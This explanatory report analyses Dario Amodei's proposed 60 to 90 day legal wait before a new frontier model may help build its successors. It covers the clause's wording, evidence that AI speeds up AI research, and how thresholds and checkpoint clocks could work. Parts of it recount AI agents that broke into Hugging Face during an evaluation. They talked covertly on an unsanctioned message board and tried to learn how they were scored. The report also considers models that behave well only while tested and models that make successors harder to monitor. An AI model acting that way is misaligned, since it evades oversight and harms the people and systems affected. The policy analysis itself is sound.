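# Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 day legal wait before a new AI model may help build better ones

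## What Amodei proposed

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, proposed that US law require AI developers to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The rule would bind only companies at or near the frontier of AI capability, according to a summary by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Amodei wants to slow the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, to keep it from "accelerating out of control", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

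Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his suggestions "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", and the rule on waiting is one sentence of that outline. The sentence still deserves a close reading, because anyone who turned it into law would have to decide what each phrase means.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

Amodei wants a waiting period "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a "qualified agency" would have the discretion to increase substantially. During that period, "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" could not be used "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, quotes Amodei's sentence in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes it in the same words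 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves out what the new model should be compared with. A lawmaker could choose the developer's own previous model, the best model on public sale, or the best model that any company holds in-house. Each choice would cover different models. For example, a company half a year behind its rivals might train a model far better than its own last one without advancing the frontier. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version of the wait, which Amodei announced in the same essay, covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted by Häggström, which at least suggests a comparison with the whole field.

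The word "significantly" suggests that the small revisions companies constantly make to their models would not trigger the wait. When Lifland estimated what the wait would achieve, he instead assumed that it applied to every incremental improvement, which he called a generous assumption.

The next phrase, on enhancing future frontier models, forbids using the new model for capability research, meaning work to make future models more able. The sentence does not forbid a developer to train, test or sell the new model. On a natural reading, the ban also does not cover safety research, meaning work to make models better behaved, better understood, better monitored or harder to steal or misuse. Anthropic has taken that view of its own trial. Parekh reports that safety and security work can still use the new model during the 14 days.

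The phrase "cannot be used" does not specify who would be using the new model or who would own the future models. Read literally, the ban would also prevent a rival company from renting the new model to develop a frontier model of its own. Anthropic's trial is narrower, since it is only a promise about what Anthropic will do. The ban is also limited to "future frontier AI models", so a developer could apparently use the new model at once to improve a small or specialised model that is far from the frontier.

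Amodei's words "perhaps" and "initially" mark the 60 to 90 days as a starting point. As he words the sentence, the agency may lengthen the period but is given no power to shorten it. He also doesn't specify there when the period begins. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) interpret it as running from the end of training to the model's first use in the company's own AI research. The wording of Anthropic's trial, which counts its 14 days from "after training", supports their reading.

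### How developers make a frontier model, and where the wait falls

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the frontier. Its abilities are stored in its weights. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) describes weights as the settings that a model learns during training. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

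Later training turns this raw predictor into something useful. Developers train it to follow instructions and behave as they want, and they give it tasks to attempt. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt and software adjusts the weights to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Throughout training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that the company can test, run, or train further in several directions at once, so it can be hard to say exactly when training ends.

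Once the company has a model it likes, it can deploy it internally, release it to the public, or both. Internal deployment means using the model inside the company, whether or not the public has it; staff may have it write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Public release gives customers access. Internal deployment often comes first, and some models are never sold. Amodei distinguishes the two, writing of "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment" in a passage that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

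The wait would run from the end of a model's training until the company may use that model internally to help build its successors. Suppose a company finishes training model B on 1 March and faces a 60-day wait. Until 30 April, the staff preparing model C may use the older model A, but not B, to help them write training code, choose data and run experiments. Safety staff may study or use B from the first day. Work on C can continue throughout the wait, and the company may even begin pretraining C in April, provided that B was not used to help with it. Gould and Bostock also point out that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

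### Recursive self-improvement as a range

Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement (RSI), which he defines broadly, in the passage that Lifland reproduces, as the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. He complains that people often treat RSI as something that either happens or does not, when it covers a broad range of activities. Anthropic and other companies have for years had AI models write code for filtering training data, or make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient, jobs he calls "mundane and unremarkable". At the other extreme, which he calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor on its own, and that successor would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He says that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

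Other sources use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) only when no human is involved. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, defines RSI as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Parekh describes three stages and applies the term only to the last, in which no human is in the loop. He places the industry in the middle stage.

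Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is well under way in the broad sense of the term, but it has not happened in the narrow sense. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

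The effect of a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) also depends on how RSI is defined. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters called for a ban outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading. A ban on RSI in Amodei's broad sense would outlaw a data filter that a model had written, while a ban in the narrow sense would forbid something no company can yet do and would not affect the current acceleration. Amodei therefore asks for "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes", and the waiting period is the method he finds promising.

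The wait is unusual, though, because it restricts models by age, regardless of the kind of work. On its first day, a significantly more capable model could not even write a data filter for the next frontier model. On day 91, unless the agency had extended the wait, it could do any of the work, including building its successor unaided. In his heading for this part of the essay, Amodei proposes a speed limit "to prevent full RSI", but the clause by itself would only slow full RSI down, by making each generation wait before it could start on the next. Gould and Bostock quote him using a more fitting comparison, "a control rod", which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the reaction at a safe rate. Another part of the law would have to ban models from building their successors alone.

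### From three steps to five principles

The proposal was Amodei's second of the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he had argued that AI companies must slow how fast they make their models more capable so that work on the risks could keep up. He called this pacing and said that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

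The November essay takes up the second step and, as Häggström remarks, begins to put numbers on it. Its outline for a federal law has five principles. In the numbering that Mowshowitz (2026) follows in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the wait is the fourth:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they began to train it or to deploy it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents that it caused.
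2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test and audit frontier models, and the government could block a release or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.
4. A speed limit, in the form of the waiting period, would hold back the use of new frontier models to improve later ones.
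5. The law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The wait, which is the fourth principle, expires whatever the developer did with the time, unless the agency extends it. Under the fifth principle, the delay ends when the developer gets permission by showing that its safeguards have caught up. Amodei wants the whole package to be a federal minimum, "a floor rather than a ceiling" in words that Mowshowitz quotes, with states free to go further in most areas.

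Amodei presents the waiting period as "a promising proposal". Lifland points out that the AI Futures Project had already written about the same idea under the name "deployment lags". As far as Parekh can tell, though, Amodei is the first head of a frontier company to call for a government speed limit on RSI.

### What the proposal is not

The essay also described steps that Anthropic was taking on its own, and much of the first day's news coverage didn't distinguish them from the essay's proposals. Two of these steps sound like the proposed rule.

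| | Proposed law | 14-day trial | Pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hold back | Companies at or near the frontier | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What they may not do | Use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models | Use a new model that advances the frontier in research aimed at improving future models | Begin pretraining the next generation of models |
| For how long | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend this | 14 days after training | At least six weeks, from November to January |
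| Standing | Outline in an essay | Voluntary experiment | Voluntary decision about one generation of models |

Nolan first says that Anthropic is slowing the *release* of its next model, and only then explains that the company has delayed its training. Johnson goes further and describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release, combined with a limit on its use by employees. The release pause and the limit on internal use were separate decisions about other models, as the passages Johnson quotes from Amodei show. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It had also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguishes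 the release pause, the pretraining delay, the trial and the proposed law.

The proposed wait would postpone one use of a finished model, whereas a pretraining delay postpones the start of making one. Anthropic's capability research continues during its pretraining delay, as Lifland notes, and its newest finished models can contribute to that research. Under the proposed law, a company could begin pretraining at any time, as long as its newest model had not helped. Only the proposed law, if Congress passed it, would apply to OpenAI, Google and any other rival.

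## The reasons given for making developers wait

Amodei does not set his case out as a formal argument, but it depends on five claims:

1. AI already does a growing share of AI research.
2. A better model therefore speeds up the making of the next one.
3. This loop could turn out new models faster than people can test and understand them.
4. A fixed delay in the loop limits how fast it can run.
5. Developers and outside evaluators will use the time gained to find and fix faults.

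Someone could accept that AI does much of the research and still think the wait pointless, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### How much of the research AI already does

Some of the most direct figures come from OpenAI, whose researchers hand tasks to AI agents. These are models that work through a job on their own with tools such as a code editor. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, in October 2026 the agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

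The 46% is a share of the tasks that staff chose to hand over, not of all OpenAI's research. Researchers presumably keep the work they expect an agent to do badly. OpenAI had announced in September, in an earlier post also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of agent activity.

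METR, which is outside the companies, found similar results when it tested public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

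The models did much worse on tasks in the same update that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer at once, and a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong.

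AI does a large and growing share of the well-specified work, but there is much less evidence that it decides what to try.

### Whether better models speed up the next ones

The fullest evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed staffing data, employee surveys, the computing power used in training, and the test scores of released and unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

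METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. METR's overall estimate that the pace has doubled is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

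The pace could have quickened for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the amount of computation used in training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The result also relies on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change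 of pace. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, though much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

Anthropic's own figures are about the same. In August, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two in its public risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company thought in the private version that a speed-up above two was plausible, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Both numbers come from one company's data, so they are weaker support than they look, but they are better evidence than staff impressions. In May, METR (2026) had found that a survey of model use in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size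 and framing.

A doubling would also not prove that the loop is self-sustaining, meaning that each improvement in AI produces enough further improvement to keep the pace rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, the extra labour adds to total research effort, and the extra effort yields more capable models. He thinks METR's findings show the first link to be much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain, because researchers need computer chips to test their ideas, and more ideas don't help much if the chips are all in use. He thinks a doubling without a matching surge in compute rules out the strictest version of that objection, but a shortage of chips could still limit progress later.

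John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a related limit to Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the tasks it does poorly slow down the rest of the work. If coding takes half of a project's time, even instantaneous coding would only halve the total.

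Forecasters who know all this still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively within three years with a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such explosive improvement above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Even if Erdil is right, a lawmaker who dismissed this possibility would be ignoring a risk of at least 10%.

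METR estimated the effect of all the AI that Anthropic uses, but the wait would remove only the newest model and leave its predecessor in use. The effect of the wait therefore depends on how much the newest model adds to the one before it, which a doubling over a year does not show.

### Whether the loop could outpace testing

One of the two reasons Amodei gave in September for calling for a slower pace was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that, mainly because of this ability, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and that its progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

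The other was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents broke into the platform in July 2026 during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, though nobody had asked them to attack it. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Amodei described them as "a fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

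The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried about what would happen when the same fault occurred in a more able model. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also declined to treat the attack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

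The attack is good evidence that developers do not fully understand what they have built, but weaker evidence for this particular rule. The agents did harm during a test, without helping to build a successor, so a ban on using them for capability research would not have affected that test. The case for the wait has to be that faults like this one become more dangerous if new models arrive before anyone has worked out what went wrong with the last one.

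Testing may speed up as well. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, and gives this as one reason for building one. If AI doubled the speed of both capability and safety research, testers would not fall behind. But METR's results suggest that the two will not speed up equally. Models do best at work that software can score, which includes much capability research. Designing a good test of an unfamiliar model takes judgement, and METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed.

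A recent outside check also arrived late. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Anthropic could have used the models to help build their successors during that time.

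### What a fixed delay does to the loop

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it "limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted by Gould and Bostock). When an atom in a reactor splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Operators lower the rods until each split causes, on average, just one more.

A control rod reduces the number of new splits that each split causes, whereas the wait would only put more time between one model and the next, without reducing how much each improves on the last. A closer parallel is the under 1% of neutrons that emerge some seconds after the split instead of at once. These slow the chain reaction enough for operators to control it with rods.

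In an invented example, each model needs 30 days to build the next. With no wait, about 12 generations fit in a year. A 60-day wait lengthens each cycle to 90 days, so about 4 fit, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to 120 days, so about 3 fit. If building takes *b* days and the wait lasts *w* days, the number of generations in a year is 365 / (*b* + *w*). The table applies this formula to three invented building times.

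| Days each model needs to build the next | Generations a year, no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The wait has the greatest effect when the loop is fastest. A 60-day wait cuts the number of generations in a given period by a quarter if each takes 180 days to build, and by more than nine-tenths if each takes 5. However quickly models learn to build their successors, a 60-day wait allows at most about 6 generations a year and a 90-day wait about 4. This is the best argument for a fixed number of days. If Erdil is right and the loop stays slow, the rule is a comparatively small burden, and if Kokotajlo is right, it limits the number of generations when a limit would be most useful.

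The formula covers only chains in which each model builds the next. Researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the true slowdown would be smaller than the formula gives, perhaps much smaller. The wait also limits how many steps a company can take in a year, but not how large each step is. A company that could start a new cycle only four times a year would have good reason to save up its ideas and make each step as large as possible. Testers would then have fewer new models to test, but each would differ more from the one before.

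Amodei is fairly modest about what a short delay can do. In a passage quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's 14 days are enough to prevent "the tightest version of the RSI loop", in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. Reece, a software developer, agrees that this would limit the "recursive" part. In the invented example, a 14-day wait would still allow about 8 generations a year. Häggström attacks the pledge by supposing that only six more generations may separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

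### What two or three months of testing can find

When people first proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. Studying their alignment, meaning whether they reliably do what people intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believes that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two, and they used it for alignment research, they could greatly reduce the risk.

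Two critics doubt that even this would be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that people are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that well-run, moderately cautious companies can make AI safe.

The wait would give testers two or three months with each new model, and whether that is useful depends on the kind of fault the model has.

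Some faults show up quickly because testers can run many copies of a model at once. If a model cheats on one task in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of catching it at least once, and with enough computing power they could run those in days. They could also quickly catch a model that helps with a dangerous request when a user rephrases it, or one that tries to tamper with its own grader. Sixty days is ample for finding these faults, and testers are more likely to run short of chips or skilled staff than time.

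Investigations that rely on people take longer. METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted 78 days, and publication took another week. If a wait had begun the day METR arrived, 60 days would have run out before the staff finished, while 90 days would have just covered the work. But METR was studying a whole company's research, and a team that already knew the company could probably examine a single model faster.

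Other faults could go undetected however long the testing lasts. A model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, and repeating the test for another month would not expose it. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents acting together, so an evaluator who tested agents one at a time would probably have missed the behaviour. A longer wait helps find such faults only if someone uses the time to invent a better test or develop ways of looking inside the model.

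The faults that matter most here may be the hardest to catch. For example, a new model preparing training data for its successor might introduce a slight bias that makes the successor harder to monitor. The fault would appear in the successor, not in the model under test. The wait itself makes the fault harder to observe, because the rule bars the new model from doing real capability research during testing. Evaluators could give the model mock research projects and discard the results, but they couldn't see it work on a real successor until the wait ended.

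The wait by itself also would not require a developer to look for faults in a new model or fix any it finds. If Congress passed it without the other rules in Amodei's outline, a company could lawfully leave its new model idle for 60 days and then use it to help build the next one.

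## Deciding which models must wait and when the wait begins

Before testing even starts, a developer has to know whether its new model must wait, and from which day. Amodei's sentence settles neither point.

### Two tests that cover different models

A model can meet the proposed law's test, "significantly greater capabilities", without meeting the 14-day trial's test, "advances the frontier of capabilities", and vice versa. Suppose the best model anywhere scores 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lawmakers count a gain of 5 points as significant. If its developer trains a successor that scores 171, the trial's wording covers the new model because it advances the frontier, but a one-point gain is too small for the law. Now suppose a rival whose last model scored 155 trains one that scores 165. If the law compares each model with its developer's previous one, the rival has to wait. Under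 the trial's wording, the rival would not have to wait, because its new model still scores below the leader's.

It's unclear whether a rival company should have to wait if its new model is weaker than one that other people have already had time to study. The argument for waiting is that the rival's own staff and safeguards have never dealt with a model this capable.

The best in-house model can be far ahead of the best public one, so it matters which is the baseline. In *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), Brinton used METR's data to calculate that the models available to Anthropic's staff between late February and late September 2026 were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones, on Anthropic's version of the index. With a public baseline and a 5-point threshold, a typical in-house model would have been at or near the threshold even if it was no better than the one staff already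 had.

An in-house baseline avoids this problem, but companies don't know what models their rivals hold in-house, so an agency would have to collect everyone's scores and tell each developer the score to beat. Only the developer's own earlier models give a baseline it can always check itself.

### Ways to measure a gain

Existing laws mostly rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and that the AI safety laws of California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. Compute is fairly easy to measure and verify. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, so they would know early whether to plan for a wait.

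But the rule for the wait has to distinguish large improvements from small ones, and these thresholds only identify large models. By June 2025 at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold, and Sexton cites a projection that 239 will have passed the American one by 2030. Many of those will be far behind the frontier.

A lawmaker could instead use a ratio, so that a model had to wait if it took, say, twice the compute of its predecessor. That would still ignore every gain from better methods, which the wait is meant to slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute.

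An index of benchmark scores is closer to what Amodei's clause describes, but a developer learns the score only after training. An index can also hide a narrow gain. If a model improved by ten points on a test of designing AI experiments and did not improve on any other test, a simple average of 40 tests would rise by only a quarter of a point, even though designing AI experiments is the skill that worries Amodei.

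Companies normally want high scores, but the wait would also give them a reason to want low ones, because a low score would let them use the model sooner. A developer could lower the score by testing the model with few tools, little time to reason or poor instructions, so somebody else would have to run the tests.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, perplexity, eight days before Amodei's essay. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict an enormous body of data, and that later techniques mostly harness that intelligence, so he wants companies to compare their models by perplexity.

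Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Engineers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

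Here *n* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average, and lower values are better. If a model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the two tokens of a short text, the log-perplexity is (0.22 + 1.61) / 2, or about 0.92. The perplexity is 2.5, which means the model does as well as if it were guessing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

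OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity on a set of its own internal source code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). This means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average (geometric mean). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but he does not know what they will be.

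He proposes that companies agree on common limits based on perplexity, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Lawmakers could also use perplexity to trigger the wait, by holding back any model whose log-perplexity had fallen by more than a set amount.

A perplexity trigger would ignore everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and the move to models that reason before they answer, and a perplexity trigger might not have required a wait for any of it.

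Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress perplexity does not capture. He fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each model's score on the Epoch index from its log-perplexity and release date. Among models that predicted text equally well, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier as a whole. So about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%) would not have shown up in perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the closed companies' models, especially if a limit on perplexity pushed them to put all their effort into later training.

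Companies also cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 120 for each. A company that cuts the paragraph into 120 tokens reports a log-perplexity of 1.0, while one that cuts it into 150 reports 0.8. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look better than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead easily fixes this, and Ivanov corrected for the problem in his own data.

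Cheating may be harder to prevent. To avoid a wait, a developer would have to make its model look worse at prediction. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. An auditor would notice that, but Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Manheim agrees that this is simple if the developer knows the test text, though he thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures. An auditor could at least choose the text and keep it secret.

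Each measure misses different improvements, so the safest rule would make a model wait if it showed a large gain on *any* of them. A rule that required a large gain on all of them would exempt a model whose improvement came entirely after pretraining.

### What a statute needs

A law that left "significantly" undefined would be hard to obey. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that under a vague definition some companies would do more than the law required, at needless cost, and others would break it by accident. Congress could write a precise number into the statute, but it amends laws slowly, and the right number might change within months. An agency can update a number faster and knows more about the subject, though courts can strike down its regulations on grounds that don't apply to statutes.

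The usual compromise is for Congress to write the general test and an agency to fill in the detail. Congress would have to give the agency that power explicitly. American courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law (*Chevron* deference), but the Supreme Court has ended that practice. If the statute contained only the phrase "significantly greater capabilities", a judge might replace the agency's reading with a different one.

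Congress could set a provisional threshold for the wait until the agency acts, so that the rule works from its first day. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, took this approach. It set its own compute thresholds and told a state agency to replace them from January 2027. If the state agency had missed that date, the original numbers would have stayed in force.

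### When the clock starts

Anthropic's 14-day period begins "after training". Read literally, that wording does not cover a checkpoint that staff use during training. A law with the same wording would let a developer use a nearly finished model for capability research until training ended, when the wait would begin.

The wait could start with the first checkpoint, with the last one, or separately for each checkpoint on the day the developer files its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file to identify it. As Records Authority's *Checksum* explains, changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. The auditor can therefore hold the hash without seeing the weights, and later check whether a model in use is the one whose hash the developer filed.

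A product name would not reliably identify which models must wait. Companies can change a model without renaming it, so today's "Model 4.5" may differ from tomorrow's, as *safety cases we can check together 2* points out.

In this invented example, a model is subject to a 60-day wait. The developer saves checkpoint P at the end of pretraining on 1 March 2027, Q after a round of reinforcement learning on 1 April, and the finished model R on 1 May. It files the hashes of P and Q on the days it saves them, but files R's ten days late, on 11 May. The last three columns of the table give the first day staff could use each checkpoint for capability research.

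| Checkpoint | Saved | Clock starts at first checkpoint | Clock starts at last checkpoint | Clock starts when hash is filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 March | 30 April | 30 June | 30 April |
| Q | 1 April | 30 April | 30 June | 31 May |
| R | 1 May | 1 May | 30 June | 10 July |

If the wait begins at the first checkpoint, the 60 days run out while the model is still in training, and staff can use the finished model, R, on the day they save it. Testers would have had time with P, but P had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning that may have taught R to cheat.

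Starting the wait at the last checkpoint gives testers the full 60 days with R, but it holds back P for 121 days. It also requires someone to say which checkpoint is last. A developer that trains a model continuously might never have a last checkpoint, and then the wait would either never begin or never end. A developer in a hurry could declare Q the last checkpoint and describe R as a minor update.

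Starting the wait at filing avoids this argument. A developer cannot file before the weights exist, because it needs them to calculate the hash, and filing late only delays its own use of the model. In the example, filing R ten days late would delay its use by ten days. If the developer filed a checkpoint every week, its staff would always have one between 60 and 67 days old to work with.

The drawback is that repairs also have to wait. If testers found a fault in R on 1 June and the developer fixed it the next day, the repaired model would have a new hash and so start a new 60-day wait. A company might then prefer to keep the faulty version. The law could let a sufficiently similar checkpoint count the time the earlier one had already waited, but the hash cannot show how similar they are, because any change, however small, alters it. An evaluator would have to test both checkpoints and decide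 whether they are similar enough, and even a little extra training can change a model's behaviour a good deal.

### Anna Wang's scheme

Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) gives the most detailed version of the filing rule. It appeared on 11 November, 19 days before Amodei's essay. Under her rule, staff may use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of calendar days after the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. Her rule forbids more than Amodei's clause, which restricts only capability research.

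The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. Wang expects to need longer waits because more capable models are starting to show faults that take longer to bring out, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory. Ten days looks short even for current models. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Ten calendar days include at most eight business days.

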